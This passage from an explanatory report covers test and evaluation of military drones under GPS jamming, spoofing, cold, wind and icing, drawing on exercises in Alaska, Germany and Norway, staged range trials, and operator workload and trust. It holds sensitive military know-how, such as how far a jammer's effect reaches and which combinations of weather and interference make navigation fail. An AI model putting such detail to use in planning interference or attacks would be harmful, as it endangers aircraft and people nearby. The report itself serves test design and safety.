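These are one-way distances. A drone that has to return within the 10 minutes can fly only 3.8 kilometres out, because it flies one leg at 8 metres per second and the other at 32. If the wind is behind it on the way out, it reaches that limit after two minutes. If the crew waited until half battery, after five minutes, to turn it back, the drone would be 9.6 kilometres away and would need 20 minutes to get home.

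The same headwind affects slower drones more. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza calculate that the DJI Mavic 3, a popular camera drone, goes furthest on one charge at about 13 metres per second in still air. At that airspeed, the headwind would leave it moving over the ground at walking pace. The pilot can fly faster, but that takes more power.

### Heat, rain and poor visibility

Hot air is thinner, so rotors need more power. In the formula that Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza use, the power needed to hover is inversely proportional to the square root of the air's density. At 40 °C the air is about 8 percent thinner than at 15 °C at the same pressure, and hovering takes about 4 percent more power. At −20 °C hovering takes about 6 percent less power than at 15 °C, which is far too little to make up for the cold's effect on the battery.

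Heat causes more trouble in the battery and the electronics. *Jointly Managing Electrical and Thermal Energy in Solar- and Battery-powered Computer Systems* reports that lithium batteries generally can't discharge above 60 °C, and *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) lists heat among the causes of faster battery ageing. Manufacturers' limits can be much lower. DJI rated its Phantom 4 and Mavic drones for 0 to 40 °C, according to the Carrington Research Extension Center, an agricultural research station in North Dakota. A drone waiting in the sun can get much hotter than the surrounding air, and an autonomous one has an extra computer producing heat inside. Many processors automatically slow down when they overheat, and the software may then analyse too few images per second to track a moving target. Rain can short-circuit exposed connectors and leave drops on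 the lens. Drones at a trial in Kenya were exposed to both heat and rain.

Cloud below the aircraft hides the ground features that visual navigation relies on, darkness makes them too faint for an ordinary camera, and fresh snow covers the paths and field edges that the software matches to its map. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential reports of aviation incidents, discussed a drone that fell to the ground after its pilot flew it at −30 °C, outside the limits in its manual. CHIRP suggested that ice might have brought the drone down or that snow might have interfered with its downward-facing sensors, and added that inertial sensors can fail in the cold, but nobody could identify the cause without a detailed log.

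### What exercises in the cold have found

In February 2026 the US Army's 11th Airborne Division held an exercise near Fairbanks, Alaska. Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* reports that once the temperature fell below −20 °F (about −29 °C), many drones could fly for 10 minutes or less at full throttle. The article gives no temperature scale, but it calls a day at 18 degrees "abnormally warm", so the figures must be in Fahrenheit. The Washington Times (2026), which had a reporter with one of the brigades, wrote that batteries in small drones lasted half as long, and that drones could lose up to 75 percent of their flight time in extreme cold.

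The fall from 25 to 10 minutes in the range calculation is a 60 percent loss, so it is realistic for Alaska. It is hard to be more precise because neither outlet reports the number of flights or how long the same drones could fly in warm weather, and flying at full throttle drains any battery quickly.

The Vector AI, a drone made by the German company Quantum Systems, did much better. An electronic warfare technician told Breaking Defense that it could fly for up to three hours at minus 20 to minus 30 degrees. The internal resistance of the battery may explain some of the difference. A drone that normally flies for 25 minutes empties its battery about seven times as fast as one that flies for three hours, so it loses more voltage for its battery's size. Rain and snow were harder to handle than cold. The technician said the soldiers had not found a small drone that could fly consistently in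 more than light rain or "dry snow".

A brigade of the 10th Mountain Division had a similar experience in Germany in early 2025, at much milder temperatures. The Army gave it more than 150 drones, which soldiers flew in heavy cloud, freezing rain, sleet and snow. The brigade's commander told reporters that propellers iced over, some drones broke, others crashed, and the cold halved flight times (Defense One, *Chilling effects*). The two laboratory studies that measured batteries at 0 °C found losses of only 20 to 25 percent, so cold alone may not explain the halving, and ice on the propellers could well have contributed. The commander gave no crash rate or breakdown by weather, which would have helped separate the effects of cold and ice.

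At Cold Response 2026, a NATO exercise in northern Norway in March, almost every Norwegian army unit had the Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone. An officer who flies it told Defense News that it had performed relatively well but battery life was a key problem. The head of a US Marine drone centre also named power as one of the biggest challenges. Agreement among three forces using different drones is fairly good evidence that batteries are the most common difficulty in the cold, but it doesn't show how much battery life any particular drone loses.

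### Tablets, chargers and gloved hands

The operator's equipment runs on batteries too. *A Stochastic Hybrid Automaton for Smartphone Battery Dynamics* (2026) models how a cold phone shuts down with charge left when a sudden demand for power, such as from a bright screen and a busy radio, pulls the voltage below the cut-off. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, warns drone pilots that a phone or tablet may shut down this way during a flight, leaving them without the aircraft's location or battery status. A soldier on a range could mistake this for jamming.

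In Alaska, tablets often cracked at around minus 40 degrees. One soldier got frostbite after exposing a finger to use a touchscreen. The Army offered styluses, but they are awkward to hold in thick mittens, Breaking Defense reported. These problems don't show up in a test where an engineer operates the drone from a heated tent.

Charging is a bottleneck. Keeping one drone in the air for an hour takes two to three batteries if each lasts 25 minutes, but six if each lasts 10. The brigade in Germany asked the Army for more ways to generate power near the front, because soldiers had to charge batteries every time a drone landed. Charging in the cold can also damage batteries permanently. *Combined film and pulse heating of lithium ion batteries to improve performance* (2024) explains that fast charging at low temperatures deposits metallic lithium inside the cell. In the *Study on low-temperature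 cycle failure mechanism of a ternary lithium ion battery*, 500 cycles at −10 °C left the cell with 2.6 ampere-hours of capacity, and warming it and cycling it gently brought back only 18.3 of the original 24.5.

The soldiers in Alaska tried insulated batteries and chargers with built-in heating packs. Their commander said both worked but the division needed many more. In a long trial, testers should track each battery's history, or they may mistake a worn battery for a fault in the newest software.

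Cold affects crews as well. The Washington Times reported that US units in the Alaskan exercise lost an average of more than three soldiers a day to cold injuries, and that a Canadian battalion of 350 lost nearly 50. A drone crew of three to six people would struggle to replace its only trained pilot.

### Why jamming and weather belong in the same test

Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 flights in clear weather with satellite navigation jammed, by navigating with its camera, and 18 of 20 in thick cloud without jamming, by navigating with satellites. With both problems at once it has only inertial navigation left, and it might not complete a single flight. Multiplying the two success rates would predict about 16 successes in 20, but that assumes the problems are independent. Cloud has already led to an aborted flight near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine.

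Other combinations are less obvious.

| Weather | Interference | What the combination does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud, darkness or fresh snow | Jammed satellite navigation | The camera cannot replace the satellite positions, so the aircraft drifts |
| Changing wind | Jammed satellite navigation | The aircraft can no longer work out the wind from its speed over the ground; an error of 2 m/s puts it off by 120 metres every minute |
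| Uneven ice on the propeller | Jammed satellite navigation | Vibration disturbs the inertial sensors when the aircraft depends on them most |
| Severe cold | Jammed command link | Circling for two minutes to regain the link uses 20 percent of a 10-minute flight, compared with 8 percent of a 25-minute one |
| Headwind on the way home | Jammed command link | The automatic return starts too late and the battery runs out |

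Bad weather can also make jamming less effective. Low cloud may force a drone to fly close to the ground, where hills shield it from the jammer, although they may also block its command link. So testers can't assume that jamming and bad weather together are worse than either alone, and have to fly the drone in both at once.

Testers still need flights with one problem at a time, because combined tests are harder to interpret. If a drone crashes in icing cloud while its satellite navigation is jammed, the cause could be the ice, the jamming or both. The weather needed for a combined test may also not occur during the week testers have the range. These are good reasons to do the separate flights first, but combined tests should follow.

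Exercises have used drones and electronic warfare in the cold without measuring the combined effect. In April 2026, soldiers of the 11th Airborne Division flew drones and used electronic warfare and counter-drone equipment in the snow near Anchorage to familiarise themselves with the equipment. *11th Airborne Division MFRC Integrates UAS, C-UAS and EW Capabilities* (Vasquez, 2026) describes a simulated strike on a dummy rocket launcher but reports no temperatures, jamming strengths or failed flights.

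More trials are planned for the winter of 2026 to 2027. The Pentagon wants equipment that works down to −50 °F, or about −46 °C (Barrett, 2026, *US Army, Navy research labs team up to combat Arctic cold*). The US Army plans to test supply-hauling robots at Camp Ripley in Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

NATO's Task Force X-Arctic is running winter trials from northern Norway with drones, ground vehicles, robotic boats and underwater systems. *NATO's Drone Network Faces Arctic Winter* (Teige, 2026) reports that the trials examine whether these systems can reliably share information and coordinate with conventional forces in harsh conditions. Commanders set the objectives and the acceptable risk, and software assigns vehicles and sensors to each task. NATO had published no performance results from the winter phase by the start of December.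 Teige names wind, icing and terrain as the main difficulties for drones in Norway and does not mention jamming. A full-scale demonstration is due in summer 2027, when cold will be much less of a problem.

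## How is a sandbox trial designed and run?

Flights that combine jamming with bad weather are expensive to arrange and hard to interpret, so testers work up to them in steps. They first decide what would count as failure, then rehearse in simulation and on the bench, and then fly without interference before they add jamming and bad weather. When something fails, they fix it and fly the same case again.

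### Deciding what counts as failure

A sandbox trial needs a more specific claim to test than "the drone works under jamming". For the imagined drone that had to find a truck, the claim might be that a soldier with two weeks' training can send it to a truck eight kilometres away, and that it will then circle within 50 metres of the truck. The claim might cover flights by day, in wind of up to 10 metres per second, with satellite jamming from the third kilometre onwards. It should also give the jamming strength, measured on the aircraft.

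Some outcomes are hard to classify. The drone may reach the truck only because the soldier corrected its course by hand after its own navigation failed. The drone may arrive while the map shows it somewhere else. Someone may discover afterwards that the jammer was off. A team that decides how to score such cases after the flight will be tempted to count lucky flights as successes and discard embarrassing ones as invalid. It is safer to write the rules beforehand and have someone who does not know the result decide whether a flight was valid.

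### Rehearsing in simulation and on the bench

In the first rehearsal, the flight software controls a simulated aircraft. A crash does no damage, and the simulation can run faster than real time. Livermore and Leonard expect autonomy testers to run most of their cases this way and fly only the most important ones.

Amiri connected a navigation system to the ArduPilot autopilot and had a simulated aircraft take off, fly towards a destination and land without satellite navigation. Amiri used the true position from the simulator only to measure errors and kept it out of the navigation software. Every rehearsal needs this separation, because otherwise the software could navigate well by using the true position, which it would not have in a real flight. A simulation is also limited by its model of the aircraft, which in this case came mainly from measurements in hover and is therefore less reliable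 for forward flight.

Next, engineers connect the real flight computer to the simulated world. This can reveal problems such as a processor that is too slow to analyse the camera images. They can also feed satellite signals and interference into the receiver through a cable, so no interference escapes the bench.

A flight test can also combine real and simulated elements. In Livermore and Leonard's example, a real aircraft flies towards another that exists only in its software, which tests the collision-avoidance software without risking a collision. They suggest the same approach for loss of GPS and severe weather. But the software receives the simulated conditions directly, so the real sensors need a separate test.

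### Why switching off the receiver does not reproduce jamming

The cheapest way to test a drone without satellite navigation is to switch off its receiver. This tests the backup navigation well, but the software immediately detects that it has no satellite positions. As a drone approaches a jammer, the positions may become less accurate before they stop, and they may return when the drone passes behind a hill. The software must accept or reject them each time. The imagined drone, which kept using bad positions for forty seconds, would have passed a test with its receiver switched off.

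An accident in New Mexico shows how uneven the effects of jamming can be. On May 14, 2026, an air ambulance crashed into a mountain after flying through an area where the US military was jamming GPS. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, the pilot reported losing GPS. Ground stations had been recording the aircraft's position broadcasts every two or three seconds, but began receiving them only about once a minute. The broadcasts returned to normal after air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming, and became sparse again when controllers allowed jamming to resume. Another tracking device on board reported GPS positions for the whole flight. The report does not explain the gaps, but their timing suggests that jamming caused them. Switching off a receiver would not have produced this mixture of lost,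 intermittent and apparently normal positions.

### Adding one stress at a time

The first real flight is a baseline in mild weather without interference. Testers then add one stress at a time, starting at a low level. If weak jamming sends the drone off course, they can repair that fault before risking the aircraft in stronger jamming. They test combinations of stresses last.

Each flight needs a record of the aircraft, the interference and the operator. The record of the operator, which is easy to neglect, should include the control inputs, a screen recording and what the crew said, all timed by the same clock as the aircraft's log.

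Suppose the position error passes the agreed limit at 10:14:20, a warning appears at 10:14:50 and the soldier takes control at 10:15:05. The software took 30 seconds to warn her, and she took 15 seconds to act. If the clock on the screen recording is 20 seconds slow, the recording shows the warning at 10:14:30. The software then appears to have taken 10 seconds and the soldier 35, so the engineers may retrain her instead of repairing the software.

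DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy programme, which ran from 2015 to 2018, is a well-documented example of testing in stages. Three teams, led by the University of Pennsylvania, Draper with MIT, and Scientific Systems Company, wrote software for the same model of drone. Norton and Yanco describe four experiments on increasingly difficult courses.

| Date | Course | Reached the goal | Returned to the start |
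| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2016 | Mock warehouse inside a hangar | 71 of 120 runs (59%) | Not part of the task |
| November 2016 | Open ground, dense tree lines, a container or building to avoid | 39 of 136 (29%) | 19 of 136 (14%) |
| January 2017 | More complex vegetation, tree canopy, structures to fly through | 91 of 253 (36%) | 38 of 253 (15%) |
| May 2017 | Scrub, then a warehouse interior, then back outside | 49 of 303 (16%) | 23 of 303 (8%) |

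The courses got harder, so the falling success rates don't mean that the drones got worse. The software may have improved a lot, and in January 2017 a drone reached the programme's target speed of 20 metres per second. But the rates don't measure how much the software improved, because the courses changed each time. Flying one old course again at every stage would have helped, though it would have taken some range time.

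Other parts of the design are worth copying. A run counted as reaching the goal only if the drone entered an imaginary cylinder around the target, about 12 metres in radius and 5 metres high. In the warehouse, the testers moved obstacles and starting points between runs so that teams couldn't tune their software to one layout. A pilot also flew each task by remote control, using the same type of drone with 1.4 kilograms of added weight to match the teams' equipment. If a skilled pilot can't complete a course, an autonomous drone's failure on it may reveal little about the autonomy.

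The programme did not test jamming. Its drones had no GPS from the start, so they never had to detect that GPS had become unreliable.

### Repairing the drone and flying again

After a failure, the engineers look for the cause in the logs, change one thing and repeat the case that failed. They can first replay the recorded sensor data through the new software. But if the new software would have turned left where the old one flew straight on, the recording doesn't show what the camera would have seen after the turn. The engineers need a new simulation or a flight to test what happens next.

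One successful repeat may be luck, but a fault that occurs in half of all flights would be absent from five in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

The team should then repeat cases that the drone already passed, because a repair can cause new failures. For instance, a stricter rule for rejecting satellite positions may also reject correct ones.

Changing one thing at a time is slow, and a company with four days on a test range may reasonably change three things overnight. If the drone then works, the company does not know which change helped, or whether one of them made the drone worse. It can find out later in simulation if it kept every version of the software.

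### Covering 24 combinations with 12 flights

Suppose the testers want to try four interference states, three weather states and two light levels. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, which may be more than they can test in a week on the range.

Many faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as satellite jamming and low cloud, so the trial covers every pair of conditions. There are 26 pairs: 12 of interference and weather, 8 of interference and light, and 6 of weather and light. Each flight covers one pair of each kind, so the 12 pairs of interference and weather require at least 12 flights. The following 12 flights cover all 26 pairs.

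| | Calm | Strong wind | Low cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interference | Day | Night | Day |
| Satellite jamming | Night | Day | Night |
| Satellite spoofing | Night | Day | Day |
| Command-link jamming | Day | Night | Night |

Each cell is one flight, so the trial combines every interference state with every kind of weather. Every row and column includes both day and night flights, so each interference state and each kind of weather is tested at least once by day and once by night.

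The number of flights saved grows as testers add conditions. Flying at four altitudes as well would raise the number of combinations to 96, but 16 flights could cover every pair of conditions.

The plan also helps to identify why a flight failed. Suppose only the flight with spoofing and low cloud by day fails. The drone has coped with spoofing by day in strong wind, and with low cloud by day without interference. The likely cause is therefore the combination of spoofing and low cloud, or of spoofing, low cloud and daylight. Repeating the flight at night, with the other conditions unchanged, would help to show which.

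The plan's 12 flights cover only half of the 24 combinations, so they can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as satellite jamming, strong wind and darkness. During jamming, the camera can correct for the wind by day, and compass and airspeed may be enough on a calm night, but on a windy night the drone could miss the truck by hundreds of metres. Testers who understand how the drone navigates can predict such cases and add them to the plan.

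The plan can also miss an intermittent fault, because it tests each combination of interference and weather in only one flight. A later section covers how many flights each combination needs.

Testers can't control the weather, so it makes sense to work through the table by column. On a windy day they fly the four windy cases, two in daylight and two after dark, and the flight without interference is that day's baseline. But permission to jam may cover only certain hours. The notice to pilots in force on the night of the New Mexico accident covered jamming from 9 p.m. to 12:29 a.m. local time. A team restricted to those hours could not fly the daytime jamming cases.

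### Fixed plan or adaptive search

Testers can follow a fixed plan, choosing all the flights beforehand, or run an adaptive search, using each result to choose the next flight. They usually use an adaptive search to quickly find the conditions at which failures begin.

Suppose a drone copes when the jamming at its receiver is 20 dB stronger than the satellite signal and fails at 52 dB. Finding the limit to within 2 dB with a fixed plan takes 15 flights, one at each 2 dB step in between. An adaptive search starts at the midpoint, 36 dB. If the drone succeeds there, the next flight is at 44 dB, and if it fails, at 28 dB. Each flight halves the remaining interval, so four flights are enough.

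The search is reliable only if more jamming is always worse. Moderate jamming can do more harm than heavy jamming if the receiver keeps producing bad positions and the software never switches to its backup. A drone might therefore fail between 30 and 34 dB, succeed between 36 and 46, and fail again above that. After a success at 36 dB, the search would move upwards and never find the lower failure region. A lucky success at a level where the drone usually fails can also send the search too high.

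Adaptive tests also make it hard to estimate a success rate. They concentrate on conditions where the drone is close to failing, so a high number of failures could come from a poor drone or an effective search. A fixed plan is better for comparing two drones or two versions of the same software, because both face the same conditions.

A sensible compromise is to run the adaptive search in simulation, where thousands of attempts are practical, then fly the fixed plan and the simulation's worst cases on the range. If the fixed plan uncovers a failure, the remaining flights can test similar conditions.

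### Tasks that another team can repeat

Comparing drones also requires every team to set up the task in the same way. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) describes nine tasks for small drones in cities and gives the equipment, measurements and numbered steps for each. Norton and colleagues used these tasks in more than 100 tests of eight drones for the US Army.

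To measure the reach of the command link, the operator flies the drone past markers placed every 100 metres. At each one, the operator tries basic manoeuvres and reads a target with rings that have gaps as small as half a millimetre. The result is the last distance at which everything worked. Three of the five drones tested reached the end of the test area at 1,200 metres, so their real limits are unknown. In another task, the drone has to return to its starting point by itself. From 1,200 metres away, the Skydio X2D landed 2 metres off using GPS and 41 metres off using its camera.

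In the wind test, the drone hovers in front of a large fan for five seconds in each of four orientations, and the wind speed then rises by 5 miles per hour, or about 2.2 metres per second. The drone gets full credit if it holds its position by itself and half credit if the operator has to correct it. The X2D needed the operator's help in one orientation at 11 metres per second and failed at 13.

The combined score can hide important differences. The Teal Golden Eagle scored 50 percent without the fan because the operator had to correct it in all four orientations. A drone that hovered perfectly in two orientations and failed in the other two would also score 50 percent, but would give a soldier much more reason to worry. The handbook also lists the separate results, so readers can tell the two cases apart.

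None of the nine tasks involves jamming, but the format would suit a jamming test, with the source in a fixed place and the interference strength measured at every marker.

### Keeping the drone inside the range

A drone that loses its position may fly towards people. Livermore and Leonard recommend run time assurance, in which a simple, well-tested program monitors the autonomous software and switches to a safe mode when it detects a problem. They compare this to a sandbox in which untested software can operate. But the boundary between safe and unsafe can be hard to define, and unexpected behaviour isn't always wrong.

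If the safety program relies on satellite positions, spoofing can make a drone that has left the range appear to be inside it. The safety officer therefore needs the same independent track of the drone that engineers use for diagnosis, for example from radar or cameras. The range also needs flight termination, a separate means of ending the flight, on a radio channel that the test does not jam. A cautious design ends the flight automatically if that channel fails.

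Even then, the drone needs space. Suppose it flies at 20 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground, and the safety officer takes five seconds to react. The drone covers 100 metres before the officer reacts and, if it then falls without gliding, about 90 more before it hits the ground. A tailwind of 12 metres per second raises the total from 190 to about 300 metres. Stopping the motor of a fixed-wing drone may not be enough, because one that glides ten metres for every metre of height it loses could travel another kilometre. Termination therefore has to force it down, for example with a parachute or a steep dive. If termination fails completely, the drone may travel tens of kilometres before its battery runs out.

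Keeping people away from a test area can be unpopular. The Michigan National Guard closed part of Camp Grayling from November 7 to 22, 2026, for tests of combat drones. The closure covered the opening of the deer season on land where one family had camped every year since 1930 (Brewer, 2026, *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area*).

### Keeping the interference inside the range

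Interference is harder to keep inside a test site than an aircraft is. A 1-watt jammer could make an unprotected receiver lose GPS up to about 20 kilometres away if nothing blocks the signal, as calculated in the section on jamming. Camp Grayling covers 148,000 acres, equal to a square about 24 kilometres on a side, so even a jammer at its centre could affect receivers outside it. Hills may protect receivers on the ground, but not those in aircraft overhead.

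Testers can reduce the spill by using a weaker source closer to the drone. A 0.01-watt source 1 kilometre away jams the drone as strongly as a 1-watt source 10 kilometres away, but its reach is 2 kilometres instead of 20. However, the jamming strength changes faster as the drone moves. Flying 500 metres closer to the weak source raises the jamming by 6 dB, compared with 0.4 dB for the distant one.

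Military tests can affect much larger areas. The notice for the tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico warned that GPS might be unavailable within 210 nautical miles (389 kilometres) near the ground and 366 nautical miles (678 kilometres) at high altitude. A US government safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin, 2026), describes such planned interference as routine.

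According to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the Army placed powerful jammers along the edge of the White Sands range to drown out spoofed GPS signals that could mislead civilian aircraft. The precaution is reasonable, but it means a spoofing test can take GPS away from everyone nearby.

AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from an American pilots' association, explains that pilots who lose GPS can ask air traffic control to "stop buzzer", which means halt the jamming. In the New Mexico case, the position broadcasts returned to normal seven minutes after the pilot reported the loss. At 150 knots, the air ambulance's last recorded speed, an aircraft covers about 32 kilometres in that time. At about 12:10 a.m., air traffic control told the military that the air ambulance was on a visual approach and that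 jamming could resume. The aircraft hit the mountain five minutes later, on a moonless night, and all four people on board died.

Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the medical plane's crash and expect to finish their report in 2027. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that experts consulted by the Associated Press said the pilots should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. The crew's flight briefing had included the warning about jamming. Whatever the final report concludes, a published warning is not enough protection by itself. The person operating the jammer should be able to stop it within seconds and have a direct line to air traffic control.

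Warnings don't always reach pilots either. Lisa Dyer, head of the GPS Innovation Alliance, an industry group, said a federal safety database contains cases in which the government tested without issuing a notice. Vincent (2026) reports in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* that her group has suggested the military find a larger range.

### Why suitable ranges are scarce in the United States

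A team that wants to jam GPS or radio links in the United States has to satisfy the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission, Defense News reported in 2025. Outside military bases, it also needs a waiver to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight. Many military ranges lack equipment for electronic warfare tests. The best ranges, such as White Sands, are in such demand for testing complex weapons that small companies struggle to get time there. The Defense Innovation Unit considered testing in Ukraine before it chose Alaska, where few people live near the range.

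The available jammers may also be out of date. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in 2021 that most tests used old threat systems and that testers lacked modern, software-controlled ones. An old jammer may stay on the frequencies it was built for, while a modern one can follow a drone's radio to a new channel, so a drone that does well against old equipment may still lose its link when facing a modern jammer. The Alaska trial had the same problem, whereas Gauntlet II, a Pentagon drone competition in 2026, used a Ukrainian firm as the opponent.

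In the summer of 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit formed the Range Strike Group to identify rules that delay testing and recommend changes. Will Ryan, one of its leaders, questioned whether remote Alaska needs the same restrictions as places near New York City. His doubt seems justified for many of the rules, although the New Mexico accident happened in a thinly populated area.

Access to land has improved considerably since then. In August 2026 the Army opened four ranges in the United States and one in Morocco to private companies, including those without a government contract (U.S. Army, *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, 2026). Companies apply through a website, and a staff member helps them schedule. Then Army secretary Dan Driscoll said that companies had sometimes waited 12 to 18 months. In October the Army added two sites in Indiana, one of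 them with a mock city (Harper, *Army designates 2 additional ‘permissive’ sites for commercial vendors*, 2026). The Air Force is working with the Army to open its own ranges too (Seck, *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*, 2026). The Army still warns that limited capacity may prevent companies from getting the place or date they want.

Permission to jam has expanded more slowly. In June 2026 Driscoll said the Army would look into jamming on its ranges to imitate conditions in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*. The Army then scheduled a week of electronic warfare testing for companies at Camp Grayling in September and said it expected to repeat the event every quarter. It did not specify which signals it would jam or how strongly. A company that relied on these events could repair a fault overnight but, if the week was over,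 would have to wait about three months to repeat the failed test.

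## What do operators reveal that engineers do not?

Engineers know which warnings matter and which manoeuvres cause problems for their software, so when they fly their own drone they avoid its weaknesses, often without noticing. A soldier who first saw the drone that morning doesn't know what to avoid. She uses it in ways its designers did not expect and has trouble with confusing screens and procedures. She can also judge whether it would help her do her job.

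### Unexpected use, confusing screens and usefulness

Suppose the engineers designed the imagined drone's visual navigation for flight at 120 metres. The soldier worries about jammers, so she keeps the drone at 30 metres, behind a line of trees. At that height the camera covers a strip of ground a quarter as wide, and features cross the image four times as fast, so the drone gets lost. The software meets its specification, but soldiers under threat won't fly the drone the way the engineers expected.

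A strict script would have kept her at 120 metres and hidden the problem. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which is spending $1.1 billion on cheap one-way attack drones, leaves more room for surprises. It chooses suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets, in which service members fly the companies' drones. Service members also wrote the scenarios for Gauntlet II, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Under the competition's rules (S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program*, 2026), companies did not learn the full scenarios beforehand.

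Gauntlet I, held at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026, exposed many faults outside the aircraft. Travis Metz, who leads the programme, said some companies' hardware could do the missions, but the companies faltered because their interfaces, manuals or training were poor (Zoldi, *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*). An engineer can easily miss such faults. For example, an engineer who put a navigation warning in small type in a corner of the screen will look for it there, but a soldier watching the video in the middle may not see it.

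After each mission, the operators answered several questions, including whether they would take the drone to battle. Metz said the answers to that question correlated with all the other data. Soldiers may be good judges of drones, but a soldier who has just hit the target may also give high marks for everything, in which case the rest of the questionnaire adds little. It therefore helped that, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, separate evaluators recorded strike accuracy, set-up time and the time to find the target.

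### Soldiers as opponents

An engineer running a jammer usually turns it on at the planned time. A soldier who wants to win may wait until the drone is far from its operator, or ignore the drone and look for the crew. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025) describes electronic warfare troops practising this kind of search near Fort Greely in 2025. They detected drones' radio signals and located their command links in freezing temperatures and deep snow, though Roth gives no distances or success rates. The exercise points to a failure that the aircraft's log won't show, since a drone can reach its target even as its ground station reveals the crew's position.

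Metz told senators in March that the Pentagon planned to have its counter-drone task force try to bring down every drone in Gauntlet II (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

Opponents who adapt make a trial more realistic but harder to interpret. A drone flown on Friday may do worse than one flown on Monday because the opponents have had four days to learn. Testers can compare drones under fixed jamming and run separate flights in which opponents are free to adapt, provided the testers log what the opponents do.

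### Measuring the crew as well as the aircraft

Task success belongs to the crew and the aircraft together, so it can't show which of them struggled. Testers need other measures for that.

One thing operators reveal is how long it takes them to notice a failure. Testers can measure this by having the operator press a button whenever she thinks the map is wrong. Suppose four of five soldiers notice a false position after 10, 15, 20 and 60 seconds, and one never does. The 26-second average for the four makes the result look better than it was, because it leaves out the soldier who lost the drone. Testers should also include flights without jamming and not announce which are which, because soldiers who expect a failure on every flight will watch for it more closely than they would on an ordinary mission.

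Testers also need to count how often operators take over, both when the drone needed help and when it didn't. Suppose two soldiers each supervise 40 flights, and the drone's navigation fails on 10 of them.

| | Takeovers when navigation had failed | Takeovers when navigation was working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious soldier | 9 of 10 | 12 of 30 |
| Relaxed soldier | 5 of 10 | 1 of 30 |

The relaxed soldier made the right choice on 34 flights and the cautious one on 27, but the relaxed soldier let five lost drones fly on. If a needless takeover uses only some attention, the cautious soldier is the better supervisor. When one person supervises six drones, the relaxed soldier could be better, because every needless takeover leaves the other five unwatched.

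The most widely used measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a flight, the operator gives six ratings from 0 to 100, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly she thinks she performed. She then goes through all 15 possible pairs of these items and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks an item is its weight w, and with r as its rating,

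workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Suppose she rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, poor performance 40, frustration 50 and physical demand 20, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her weighted score is 990/15 = 66. Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which here is 53, so a trial report should state the method. Because people use the scale differently, the most useful comparison is between the same soldier's scores with and without jamming.

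Operator workload counted towards the results of Gauntlet II, but S2MARTS kept the scoring method secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators used a scale like this one or relied on their impressions.

Very low workload can be dangerous too. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory is concerned about operators who rely so heavily on automation that they stop following the flight. Bethany Ranes, a scientist there, said such people can't react well to a sudden event (Lagasse, 2025, *USAARL human-focused research aims to enhance UAS effectiveness, readiness*). A workload score of 15 is a good result only if the soldier also notices failures quickly.

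The laboratory's commander wants to monitor operators' physical state during flight, so that the machine can take over tasks when a person is overwhelmed and hand them back later. This might help, but because the division of work would change during a flight, the log would have to record whether the operator or the machine was doing each task at each moment.

### Why more trust is not always better

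Suppose the drone's visual navigation works on 19 of 20 flights over farmland but only 8 of 20 over fresh snow. A soldier's trust in the drone should vary with its reliability in each condition. If she trusts it highly in both places, she lets it get lost over snow. If she distrusts it in both, she steers by hand over farmland, which tires her and makes the flight depend on a command link it didn't need.

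Testers shouldn't treat a rise in trust as an improvement in itself. A smoother map display could make soldiers trust the navigation more without making it more accurate, and they would take longer to notice failures.

In a rare study based on real flights, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined how trust changed during tests of a two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted it with software to taxi, take off, cruise and land. The team collected about 200 hours of data from 2021 to 2023, in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to the aircraft's demonstrated limit.

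Two test pilots and three engineers watched synchronised cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from their own flights. They estimated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. The team used a model in which a person takes over when their trust in the software is below the level they need.

- While taxiing, the crew needed little trust because speeds were low. A pilot sometimes took over anyway, out of impatience, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human would. The engineers thought it was working as it should.
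- During take-off, the trust needed rose with speed and risk. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software, and a sudden dip of the nose reduced trust even when it was safe.
- In cruise, the software always held its path more precisely than the test pilot, and trust grew slowly.
- Landing demanded the most trust of all.

Pilots did not always put more trust in whichever performed better, the software or themselves. To measure how the aircraft responds to its controls, the crew had to rock it back and forth at increasing speed. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control.

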